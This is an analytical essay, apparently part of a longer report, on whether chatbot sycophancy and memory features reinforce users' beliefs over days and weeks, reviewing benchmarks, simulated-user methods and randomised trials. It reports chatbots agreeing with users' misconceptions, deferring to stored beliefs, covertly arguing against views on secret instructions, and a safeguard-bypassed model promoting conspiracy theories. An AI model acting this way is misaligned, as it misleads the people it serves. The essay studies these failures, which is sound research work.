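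The researchers tested seven models, all from around 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two versions of Gemini 1.5, two of Llama 3, and Mistral-Large. Each model read the current session and estimated the user's views. In a second condition, it also received the five most relevant earlier sessions. Adding these sessions raised the models' accuracy after evidence-driven changes by an average of 0.09, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and GPT-4o reached 0.83.

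BeliefShift scripts the user's beliefs, so nothing a tested model writes can change them. The benchmark also doesn't measure the model's own stance, since a model could estimate a user's views perfectly while disagreeing with all of them. Myakala and colleagues write that their results show models progressively reinforcing users' identities and that this "is already happening in current production models". The design can't support that conclusion, because no user received a reply.

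A real multi-session test would let the tested chatbot reply and then start a new conversation with the same simulated user. Suppose a model plays the man with the water bill, and on Monday the chatbot persuades him that the company rounds readings up. On Tuesday the model playing him has only the information the researchers put in its instructions. If they include Monday's whole transcript, he will probably still be convinced. If they include nothing, he starts again from his original suspicion. If they include a one-line summary such as "you now think this is likely", they set his belief directly. In every case, the researchers have chosen how much the user carries over from one conversation to the next, so the test can't measure it.

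In the two-equation loop, a simulation can estimate how strongly the chatbot follows the user (e) and how much of its own stance it keeps between sessions (d), although tests with stored memories measure d more directly. It can't establish how much of a belief a person keeps (a) or how far an endorsement moves them (c). Researchers could still run a simulated user with 50%, 80% and 90% retention to find the level at which the user's belief starts to grow from week to week. Studies with people would then be needed to find out whether real people are above or below that level.

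### How much the simulated user determines the result

Two language models can drift together without either making a mistake that would matter to a person. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, GPT-5 kept urging a user simulated by Kimi K2 to seek help. The simulated user eventually called a crisis line, rode in an ambulance and arrived at the hospital, apparently still sending messages throughout, and GPT-5 responded warmly at each stage. The researchers had instructed Kimi K2 to avoid acting out real-world events.

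A control chatbot would show how much of the drift comes from the simulator. It could ask only neutral questions, such as when the last bill arrived, and never comment on the theory. Suppose that over 20 turns, the assertiveness of the simulated man's messages, rated from 0 to 4, rises by 1.5 points with the tested chatbot and by 1.1 points with the control. Then only 0.4 points of the rise are due to the tested chatbot. Shimgekar and colleagues' conversations with and without the score come closest to this comparison.

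The prompt also sets how easily the simulated user gives in. It tells Kimi K2 to be "very trusting" and, in the conspiracy conversations, "easily seduced by conspiracies". It also forbids Kimi K2 from ending the conversation, whereas a real person might close the app after the second objection or go and ask a friend. I therefore put little weight on how far any simulated user's belief moves. Comparisons between chatbots are more reliable because each chatbot faces the same persona, but the ranking could still depend on which persona is used. For example, a chatbot that has learned to be careful with obvious mania might do well with an openly manic user but badly with one who sounds calm.

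Testing every chatbot with several simulators, from different developers and with different degrees of trust, would show whether the chatbots' ranking holds across simulators. Huang's results suggest that the choice of simulator affects at least how often chatbots fail, because a simulated user that adapted to the chatbot's replies exposed more collapses than prewritten scripts did. Researchers could also base personas on published case reports, which would make the content of the delusions more realistic, though such reports seldom record what would have changed the patient's mind.

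*DelusionEval* replays real logs instead of simulating users, which means the user can't react to the model's new reply. Larger and newer models did not consistently show fewer delusion-linked behaviours in those tests, so the large improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in the Kirgis audit may not be typical.

The judge is another source of error, particularly when it comes from the same company as the chatbot. GPT-5, for example, may overlook sycophancy in GPT-5's replies. In the Kirgis audit, replacing GPT-5's grades with human ones left the main conclusions unchanged. This supports the large differences, but even the human grades are shaky evidence for small ones. The two research assistants' scores correlated at 0.68 for suggesting outside help, but only at 0.37 for delusion reinforcement and 0.21 for sycophancy. On delusion reinforcement and sycophancy, GPT-5 agreed with each assistant more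 than the assistants agreed with each other. That could mean GPT-5 grades more consistently, but it may still be too lenient.

### Calibration against people

Researchers still need to check whether simulated users change their beliefs as people do. They could start with harmless beliefs, such as a suspicion about a water bill. Volunteers would rate a belief from 0 to 100, discuss it with either an agreeable chatbot or a sceptical one, and then rate it again. A simulated version of each volunteer, given the same starting rating and opening message, would go through the same conversation. The researchers would adjust the simulator until its belief changes matched the volunteers' in average and spread, then test it on a third chatbot that they had not used for the adjustment.

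Some existing results could serve as targets for simulated users. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, people grew more confident when the chatbot chose examples to fit their guess and far less confident when the examples were random. A good simulated user should do roughly the same. People in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* usually left their ratings unchanged after a discussion, so a simulated user that becomes more convinced in nearly every conversation is too easy to persuade.

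Matching the spread of belief changes across real users matters more than matching the average. If 95 people in 100 don't change their belief and five move by 40 points, the average change is 2 points. A simulator in which everyone moves by 2 points would match that average but miss all five people at risk. A simulator calibrated on healthy volunteers may also be inaccurate for someone who is manic or hasn't slept for two days, and researchers can't fix that by recruiting people in that state and giving them an agreeable chatbot. For those users, the best available comparison is with donated logs. A researcher can give a simulator the first half of a real conversation and check whether its next messages escalate as often as the donor's did.

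## Experiments on what chatbot memory carries forward

Researchers have to choose how much a simulated user carries over between sessions, but everything a chatbot carries over is text that they can read, edit or delete. In the two-equation loop, this text largely determines d, the share of its stance that the chatbot keeps.

### How a belief gets into a new session

Chatting with a language model doesn't change the model itself. A belief from an earlier session can affect a later reply only if software or the user puts it back into the text that the model receives. There are several ways this can happen:

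- The product extracts short facts about the user and adds them to later conversations.
- The product keeps a running summary of past chats.
- The product searches old messages and retrieves those that resemble the new one.
- The user writes custom instructions, which the product adds to every conversation.
- The user pastes in text from an earlier chat, as one of the log donors did to preserve a chatbot's personality.

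ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all keep information about users between sessions. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT can save a memory after any turn, while Claude saves memories at the end of a session. System prompts extracted by outsiders suggest that these products usually insert a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. Some assistants also use material from outside the chat. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Gemini uses web search history and Meta AI uses activity on Facebook and Instagram.

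These descriptions come mostly from 2025 sources and may be out of date. Jain and colleagues add that companies disclose little about how they build memory profiles, and that outside researchers can't test the products' own memory through the API. The experiments below therefore use memory systems sold to developers or built by researchers.

### One claim, from message to reply

Suppose the energy doesn't balance in a woman's calculation for a pendulum, and she tells a chatbot, "I may have found a flaw in physics." The chatbot replies that she has probably mixed up two units, and she says she will check.

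The memory system then writes an entry. If it reads only her messages and keeps only the main point, the entry might be "User has found a flaw in physics". That entry would leave out the word "may", the chatbot's objection and her promise to check.

On Tuesday she mentions that a friend has found a mistake in one of her steps. A good system would revise the stored entry. A system that only adds entries would hold two conflicting entries, and a system that failed to record the remark would still hold only the original.

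On Wednesday she asks which physics course would suit her nephew. A product that inserts every memory will include the entry, and one that searches for similar text probably will too, since the entry and her question both mention physics.

The model then writes its reply from her question and an entry that shows no doubt, and the reply may mention her discovery in passing. She could easily mistake this for a second opinion, although its only source is her own sentence with a word missing. The same kind of double counting produces lock-in in Qiu and colleagues' model. If the system also saves a memory of Wednesday's chat, the stored claim may become even firmer.

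### What a stored memory leaves out

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested how much gets lost when a system writes a memory. For each of 598 multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and moral choices, language models generated a short conversation in which a user expressed a misconception that favoured a wrong answer. The researchers then gave a model the question alone, with the whole conversation, or with the entries that one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) had extracted from that conversation.

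The sycophancy rate here is the share of questions that the model answered correctly on its own but then answered with the user's wrong option. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral choices |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone, asked again | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
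| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

A claim about a flaw in physics is closer to the science questions, where the effect was small. But those questions have settled answers that GPT-5.2 usually knew, and a vague private theory is less likely to have such an answer. Bensal and colleagues found almost no sycophancy in mathematics and suggest that it is strongest when questions are ambiguous.

Some of the switching on moral questions may also be defensible. In one example, the stored memory describes the user as a busy mother who sees no harm in delaying a nappy change if the baby is content, and the question is what a mother called Jenny should do. A model could reasonably treat this question as a request for advice that fits the user's own values.

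Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the extraction of memories, but their breakdown suggests presentation matters about as much. On the moral questions, the sycophancy rate was about 6% when the model received the conversation as ordinary dialogue. The rate was 12.6% when the conversation came as one block of text, 21.4% when the prompt also presented that block as memories, and 31.2% when extracted memories replaced the conversation. Extraction added about 10 points of the 25-percentage-point increase. It would have added about 15 if the researchers had made the last two changes in the opposite order.

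Leaving information out during extraction can also change the model's answers. In one conversation, the user argued that smoking habits are similar among vegetarians and meat-eaters, and the assistant replied that they often differ. Mem0 stored the user's opinion without the reply, and the model changed its correct answer to the wrong one. When the researchers replaced the entry with a summary that included both sides, the model kept the correct answer.

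The averages show the same pattern. With Mem0, pushback from the assistant made almost no difference later. Sycophancy on moral questions was 43.7% after conversations in which the assistant had supported the user's misconception and 42.1% after those in which it had pushed back. With Zep, which records some of what the assistant says, pushback lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user accepted the correction, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%. Mem0 would therefore probably keep the woman's own admission of a mistake but not the chatbot's remark about units.

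Summaries about as long as the extracted memories reduced Mem0's rate on moral questions from 41.0% to 12.8%, without worsening recall on a separate memory test. That is still about twice the rate with the whole conversation. The researchers expect summaries to work less well as histories grow and begin to contain contradictions, which would matter for someone who uses a chatbot for months.

Some evidence suggests that corrections also get lost in everyday use. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 people an emotional support chatbot with memory for 14 days and found that forgotten corrections were among the problems. No comparison group used a chatbot without memory, so the study can't show how the memory itself affected users.

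### How often a stored belief changes the answer

Pulipaka and colleagues tested the reply stage by giving models a ready-made set of memories. They define memory-induced sycophancy as a failure in which stored beliefs or attributes lead a chatbot to defer to the user, or reinforce the user's view, on a question that calls for a neutral, factual answer. Their benchmark has 200 test cases for this failure, each with a question and 4 to 16 memories. Another 200 cases test whether irrelevant memories leak into replies, and 100 test whether models use helpful memories.

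The experiment covered 18 models. An LLM judge scored each reply from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure. Each model answered every sycophancy question three times and failed the case if any of the three replies failed. The median failure rate was 97.8%. When only one reply per case was counted, the median was about 87%, ranging from 36% for GPT-5.2 to 99% for Grok 4. Newer models have since replaced the best performers in this test.

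These rates are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers ran an automated search for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then kept those that also made models outside the search fail. Their claim that the sycophancy cases "approximate deployment risk" is therefore hard to accept. The benchmark is better suited to comparing models, or to comparing the same model with and without particular memories.

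Two control experiments make the second kind of comparison. With the memories removed, five models still failed about 30% of the sycophancy cases on average. Some of those failures may be coincidences, because the judge could still see the user's stored beliefs and a reply can match a belief by accident. In the other experiment, the researchers kept 50 questions but swapped in memories from other cases. Failure rates, which had ranged from 59% to 100% across models, fell to between 6% and 42%. Since the models still received memories, most of the failures come from the content of the stored beliefs rather than the presence of a memory section.

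*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared memory systems using 1,700 test questions built from long dialogue histories of 20 people. It tested six models, each without memory and with each of four memory methods: simple retrieval of relevant text, Mem0, MemU and MemOS. An LLM judge scored resistance to sycophancy, where 100 means the model was never sycophantic. The table shows scores on 100 questions that contained a factual error related to the user's profile.

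| Model | No memory | Simple retrieval | Mem0 | MemU | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 38.6 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.6 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 55.8 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.4 | 59.8 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6 | 56.9 | 48.4 | 40.8 | 44.2 |

Adding any of these systems lowered the score by at least 26 points, while the gap between the best and worst system for a given model was 6 to 16 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that more sophisticated memory systems tend to perform worse. That is true of their overall score, which also covers irrelevant and repetitive use of memories, but not consistently of factual sycophancy. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, Mem0 did better than simple retrieval.

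They also found that memory systems returned entries even when they were unrelated to the question. The models then gave the memory text more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Attention here measures how strongly the model's calculations draw on each part of its input, so high attention to the memories doesn't prove that they caused the errors.

Discarding more memories reduces sycophancy, but it also removes useful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues tried inserting only memories whose similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0% to 60% reduced sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. Having a second model choose the relevant memories barely changed sycophancy, probably because a user's belief about physics is relevant to a question about physics. The chatbot should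 use the memory as information about what the user thinks, without treating it as evidence about physics. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests this kind of judgement with tasks in which a model should ignore a memory, limit its influence, update it or use it.

### Stored beliefs and sheer length

A long history might make a chatbot more agreeable regardless of what the history contains. Jain and colleagues tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students each used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for everyday questions in one continuous conversation, sending an average of 90 messages.

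The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the person had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's real conversations, with a memory profile distilled from those conversations, or with unrelated artificial conversations of the same length. The table shows the change in percentage points for three of the models.

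| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Unrelated conversations | Student's conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | No significant change |

For Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini, unrelated text had nearly the same effect as the student's own conversations, so most of that rise seems to come from having a long context. The Llama comparison is weaker because the model produced gibberish with many long contexts, so the researchers dropped 55% of the unrelated ones and 38% of the real ones.

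The memory profiles are shorter than the conversations they condense, so length can't explain their effect. Claude Sonnet 4's sycophancy rose 33 points with a profile but only 2 points with the full conversations, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either. But the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which might have caused much of the rise. A test with the instruction and an empty profile would measure the instruction's share.

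The advice questions were unrelated to the students' beliefs, so these results concern general flattery. In a second test, which comes closer to stored beliefs, two models explained ten political topics, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Adding a student's conversations to the context made no significant difference on average. But the match improved when the model could infer the student's politics more accurately, by 0.20 points on a four-point scale for each step in accuracy with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 0.12 with GPT-4.1 Mini. General flattery can therefore increase with any kind of context, but reflecting a particular view depends on information about that view.

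In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's own stated positions change as its context grows. They asked a model for its position, then asked again after it had debated, been exposed to persuasion, read or done research. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%. Six models also read long political texts and answered 51 survey questions, changing between 6.7% and 27.2% of their answers. Grok 4 changed the most.

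According to AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Geng, conservative texts moved the models' answers in a conservative direction and progressive texts moved them in a progressive one. Length alone wouldn't produce this pattern, but it still mattered for conservative texts, with longer ones generally producing more changes. With progressive texts, the changes usually came early or not at all. In the persuasion tests, stated positions shifted mostly in the first few rounds, but the models' choices of action kept changing as the conversation continued. Measuring only the chatbot's stated opinions could therefore miss some of the later drift.

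None of these experiments includes a person who reads the replies and comes back the next day, so they cover only the chatbot's side of belief reinforcement.

### Five days with and without memory

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Google DeepMind that varied the chatbot's memory, among other things. The analysis covers 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received a summary of all previous sessions, another's received a profile based on a questionnaire participants had completed before the study, and the third's had no personal information.

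Several outcomes changed over the five days by about the same amount in all three groups. Participants' sense of closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.15 points per session, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, and memory did not significantly affect its level or rate of increase. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness also rose at similar rates. Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes to repeated exposure. The daily change of topic is another possible cause. If everyone took the topics in the listed order, participants described an ideal relationship on the first day and a past hurt on the fourth, which could make later conversations feel more intimate whatever the chatbot did.

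Participants in all groups reported that their conversations grew deeper and more intimate, with no significant difference between groups. But the number of pieces of personal information in their messages rose by 0.25 per session in the memory group, compared with 0.16 in the group without personalisation. This result was exploratory and wasn't corrected for the many other comparisons, so it needs replication. If it holds up, memory could indirectly strengthen a reinforcement loop, because people who disclose more give the system more to store.

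The memory group was less inclined than the unpersonalised group to take the chatbot's advice, by about a third of a standard deviation, but that gap was already there after the first session, when the chatbot had no memories to use. The memory group's chatbot had different instructions from the start, including a long section on how to personalise replies, and Akbulut and colleagues say this may explain the gap. They also suggest that people resist advice from a chatbot that seems to know them too soon, but this can't easily explain a gap that appeared before the chatbot had any memories to use. Willingness to take advice then rose over the five days in both groups, at rates that did not differ significantly.

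At the end, participants judged an AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household item. The memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions than the unpersonalised group, but not significantly more of the impossible ones. Participants in all groups also came to see seeking advice from chatbots as more acceptable, though the memory group ended 0.22 points below the unpersonalised group.

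The trial did not report how confident participants were in any particular claim about the world. The closest outcomes it reported were opinions about how people should use chatbots. The topic also changed each day, so the conversations had no single belief to strengthen. The trial is therefore good evidence that five days of memory did not make people feel much closer to a chatbot, but it is not evidence for or against cumulative reinforcement of beliefs.

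### A design that isolates memory

A better test would follow one belief and vary only what the chatbot remembers about it. Each volunteer would discuss a harmless suspicion of their own with a chatbot over several sessions. At the start of each session, the researchers would prepare four versions of the chatbot's memory from the person's real history and test each version with the same fixed probe in a separate copy of the chat. For the woman with the pendulum, the probe might be "Is there a flaw in the physics of pendulums?" The table gives invented results.

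| Version | What the chatbot receives | Replies that endorse the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Memory on | The memory as the system wrote it | 60% |
| Neutral summary | A note that she raised the idea, that the chatbot suspected a unit error and that the question is open | 35% |
| Belief removed | The original memory without the belief, filled out with unrelated details to the same length | 25% |
| Memory off | No memories | 20% |

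All four versions need the same instructions about personalisation, to avoid the problem in the Google DeepMind trial. Each difference between versions then has a specific meaning:

- Memory on compared with memory off gives the full effect of the memory, which is 40 points here.
- Memory on compared with the belief removed gives the effect of storing the belief, which is 35 points.
- The belief removed compared with memory off gives the effect of having any personal context, including its length, which is 5 points.
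- Memory on compared with the neutral summary gives the effect of how the system worded the belief, including lost hedges and objections, which is 25 points.

The probes measure only the chatbot. To test whether memory strengthens the user's belief, the researchers would also randomly assign each person to one version for the whole study and ask them to rate their belief from 0 to 100 before and after every session. If ratings vary between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two groups would take about 250 people in each. Four groups would need about 1,000 people, roughly the size of the Google DeepMind trial. Adjusting for each person's first rating would reduce that number.

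Even with the chatbot's memory switched off, the woman still remembers Monday's conversation. If she opens the next one with "since energy isn't conserved in my pendulum", she reintroduces the belief in one message. The researchers should therefore run the probe before and after her first message. The first answer shows what the product carried over, and the change between the two answers shows what she reintroduced. The researchers should also record when people paste in old text, but keep those people in their assigned groups, since excluding them would remove some of the most committed users from the group without memory.

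If ratings at the start of each session rise just as fast with memory off as with memory on, the memory feature is not what carries the belief forward. The user and chatbot could still be reinforcing the belief in a loop, with the user's own recollection connecting one session to the next. If ratings rise only with memory on, the feature is necessary for the growth, and changing how it records beliefs could stop it.

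## Randomised studies with people over days and weeks

When researchers assign people to chatbots at random, the groups differ only by chance in sleep, illness, friendships and anything else that might change a belief. If people with an agreeable chatbot then become more convinced than people with a neutral one, the chatbot's agreement is the likely reason. Random assignment is the most direct way to show that a belief strengthened more than it would have otherwise.

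In *Co-Constructing Meaning with Large Language Models*, Fan and Liu followed 16 mildly or moderately distressed adults in China who talked to Baidu's Ernie Bot twice a week for four weeks. The overlap between the participants' wording and the chatbot's rose from 14.8% to 31.6%, and the participants' scores improved on a scale of how people make sense of difficult experiences. Because the study had no comparison group, these results have several possible explanations. The participants also kept a diary, which could have helped by itself, and people recruited while distressed tend to improve anyway. The overlap may have risen because Ernie Bot picked up the participants' words.

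Randomising a chatbot's behaviour measures its effect on the user, but a belief loop also requires the user to affect the chatbot. A chatbot instructed to agree will do so whatever the user writes. To test the user's effect, researchers could pair participants. One person's chatbot would respond normally, and the partner's would endorse the partner's belief equally often but at times unrelated to what the partner wrote. The partner's chatbot would correspond to the chatbot with random errors in Chandra and colleagues' model. None of the trials below includes such a comparison.

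No ethics board would approve a trial that tried to make people delusional, because it would put participants at risk of psychosis without offering them any benefit. Asking for consent wouldn't solve the problem, because participants would have to be told that the chatbot will try to mislead them, and knowing this may change how they respond. The researchers also couldn't promise to undo the damage, since delusions by definition resist contrary evidence. Researchers have therefore run trials on personal advice, politics and opinions about AI instead.

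### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran the most relevant trial, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, and analysed data from 1,364 people. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, each time choosing one of 16 personal topics. The researchers built the topics around doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical agreement could do some harm.

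All three chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o. One had instructions to agree with the user. A second step removed any validating language from each of the neutral chatbot's replies before the user saw it. The challenging chatbot also received a hidden example in which a user asked it to point out flaws in their reasoning.

Participants' certainty about their own perspective stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. It was higher with the sycophantic chatbot than with the challenging one, but did not differ significantly between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots. Pushback may therefore have lowered certainty, and agreement may have had little effect.

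This is good evidence that three weeks of agreement doesn't make people more certain in general. It is much weaker evidence about a belief loop, because participants could change topics between sessions. If someone grew surer that he should cut off his brother, then discussed his job in the next session, the second rating wouldn't measure his belief about his brother. The researchers also removed one way a belief could build up by resetting the chat history after every conversation. The chatbot could return to an earlier conclusion only if the user brought it up.

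People felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. People with the sycophantic chatbot also became almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. The gap between these two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale, but this difference appeared early and then persisted. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people. A chatbot could therefore weaken the check that friends and family provide on someone's beliefs without making the person more certain of anything during the trial.

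### Eight weeks of covert disagreement

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, followed a single belief for longer. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

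Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction (95% interval from about zero to 0.069), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points.

The effect was small partly because basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject. The researchers then gave everyone an economics news story and suggested topics for conversation, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered it. Those who did heard little about it. The sentences naming basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. Adjusting for people who never encountered the subject raises the estimated effect to only 0.068. People whose earlier chats offered more openings for the subject had more than twice as many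 persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered few, but they were no more persuaded.

Seven weekly surveys showed no growth in the effect. They could have detected a large build-up, but not a slow rise from zero to 0.034, because each estimate had a standard error of about 0.02. Many participants also first encountered the subject in the last three weeks, which left little time for them to encounter it again.

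The evidence on carry-over is mixed. One comparison suggests that the effect of passing remarks fades within days. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose chats had offered an opening to bring up basic income within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the week before it. However, people sorted themselves into these groups by what they talked about, and Velez and colleagues caution against a causal reading.

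Before the main trial, the researchers ran an experiment in which they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. This suggests that about 60% of the effect lasted, but both estimates have standard errors near 0.04, so the true share could be far lower or close to 100%. It is still one of the few measurements of how much of a chatbot's influence on people lasts for weeks. The researchers also planned a survey four weeks after the main trial ended, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. Nobody therefore knows how much of the immediate 0.36 effect from the open conversation lasted.

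The covert result doesn't estimate how strong a belief loop can be, because this chatbot opposed the user's belief and its side of the argument was fixed in advance. The chatbot also had few openings to discuss the belief, which limited this trial. Someone in a loop would provide more by bringing up the belief unprompted, perhaps every evening.

### Whether agreement strengthens a belief

In the experiment in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, GPT-4 had personalised conversations with 1,968 people. It was instructed to strengthen the person's view on an issue such as housing or immigration, to weaken that view, or to discuss something non-political. The weakening conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days. The experiment found no evidence that the strengthening conversations increased it.

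One possible reason is that people who are already confident about immigration can't become much more so on a rating scale, and they have probably heard the arguments for their own side. A new suspicion about a water bill has more room to grow. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a chatbot's attempt to strengthen a view in one exchange may work differently from validating it every day.

Other results on political agreement are mixed. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people chose policy issues to discuss with an AI. Conversations that went against their expectations of partisans reduced hostility between the parties but did not change attitudes to the issues. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made political views more extreme.

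A chatbot can make people believe something more strongly by arguing for it. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards bypassed to argue for a conspiracy theory. A corrective debriefing afterwards lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started, so the conversation must have raised it by about 13 points. The result may differ from that of the political experiment because someone with a vague interest in a conspiracy theory may never have heard a detailed case for it.

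### A trial that measured both sides

Jiang, Guo and colleagues, in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured the opinions of the user and the chatbot on the same scale. They recruited 266 American adults and gave each a controversial topic from a list of 50. Two groups debated it for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which had instructions to take the opposite side. In one of these groups, GPT-4o also received details about the participant. A control group read a fixed statement and could search the web.

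Debating the standard chatbot changed people's ratings by 0.12 points more than in the control group on a five-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot's own rating changed by 1.20 points. For the chatbot with personal details, the figures were 0.18 and 1.46. In most debates the two sides ended closer together, usually because the chatbot had changed its rating.

The tenfold difference exaggerates how much more the chatbot moved than people did. The researchers measured the size of each change and ignored its direction, so even random fluctuations in people's answers count as movement. People in the control group changed by 0.75 points on average without debating anyone, while the chatbot's change in that group was zero by definition. Before subtracting the control group's change, people who debated the standard chatbot moved by 0.87 points and the chatbot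 by 1.19. The chatbot had also been told to take a side, and part of its movement may have been a return to its usual moderate position.

Even so, the result supports the finding from chat logs and replays that users can pull a chatbot towards their view. It can't show that user and chatbot strengthen each other's beliefs, because they started on opposite sides and both moved towards the middle. If the chatbot started from a neutral position, it could move past the user's view, and repeating the debate on later days would show whether either change lasted.

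### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

Conversations with a chatbot can also change beliefs they aren't mainly about. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of the open model Llama 3.1 70B that ranged in manner from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They set the warmth by adding a pattern of numbers to the model's internal calculations. Participants talked to their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal or political topics. For half of them, the chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations.

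At the end, people who had used the warmer versions scored 4.9 points higher out of 100 on belief that AI is conscious than people who had used the colder ones. In a second group, who had only one conversation, the difference was 0.9 points and not significant. Kirk and colleagues conclude that repeated conversations are needed to change this belief.

The effect of a single conversation might have been similar to that of four weeks of sessions but faded before the survey. People in the four-week study answered right after their last session, while those in the single-conversation study answered about a month after their only one. Also surveying the second group on the day of the conversation would have distinguished fading from accumulation. The researchers also didn't assign people to the two studies at random.

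The warmer versions expressed emotions and claimed to have experiences, which gave users a reason to think AI might be conscious even if they hadn't raised the idea themselves. The warmer versions were also more sycophantic. In tests over a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used, sycophancy rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest. The trial therefore shows that weeks of talking to a warmer chatbot can lead to a different belief than weeks with a colder one, but it doesn't show which aspect of the warmth was responsible.

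Memory had a smaller effect. It raised people's impression that AI is conscious by 4.5 points but didn't make the chatbot more likeable or engaging. Memory also didn't increase closeness in the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues.

| Trial | Length | What the chatbot kept between sessions | Chatbot's direction | Topic | Measure of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 sessions in 3 weeks | Nothing | With the user, neutral or against | Chosen from 16 personal topics | Certainty after each session |
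| Velez and colleagues, covert | 8 weeks | Notes that users could import from their usual chatbot | Against the user | Free, with basic income added when it fitted | One question weekly, three at the end |
| Velez and colleagues, open | One conversation | – | Against the user | Assigned | Three questions before and after |
| Kirk and colleagues | 20 sessions in 4 weeks | Summaries, for half of the users | Warm or cold | Chosen from personal or political menus | Belief in AI consciousness at the end |
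| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 sessions in 5 days | Summaries, for one group | None set | Assigned relationship topic each day | Opinions on how people should use chatbots |
| *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* | Effects lasting up to 21 days | – | With or against the user | Political issues | Confidence in the view |
| Jiang and colleagues | One session | – | Against the user | Assigned from 50 | Rating before and after |

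The covert trial measured one belief every week, but its chatbot argued against that belief. In the sycophancy trial, the chatbot agreed with people for three weeks, but the subjects changed. None of these trials had people discuss the same belief over repeated sessions with a chatbot that agreed with them.

### Large effects in a few people

The average change in belief can be close to zero even if a chatbot greatly changes the beliefs of a few people. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 has a belief strengthened by 2 standard deviations and nobody else changes. The average then rises by 0.002 standard deviations, which is one-ninth of the standard error in the covert trial (0.018).

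To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a trial needs roughly this many people in each:

n = 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of d = 0.002 would take about 3.9 million people per group. An effect that occurs in only 1 in 1,000 people could still be important, since that would be about 900,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

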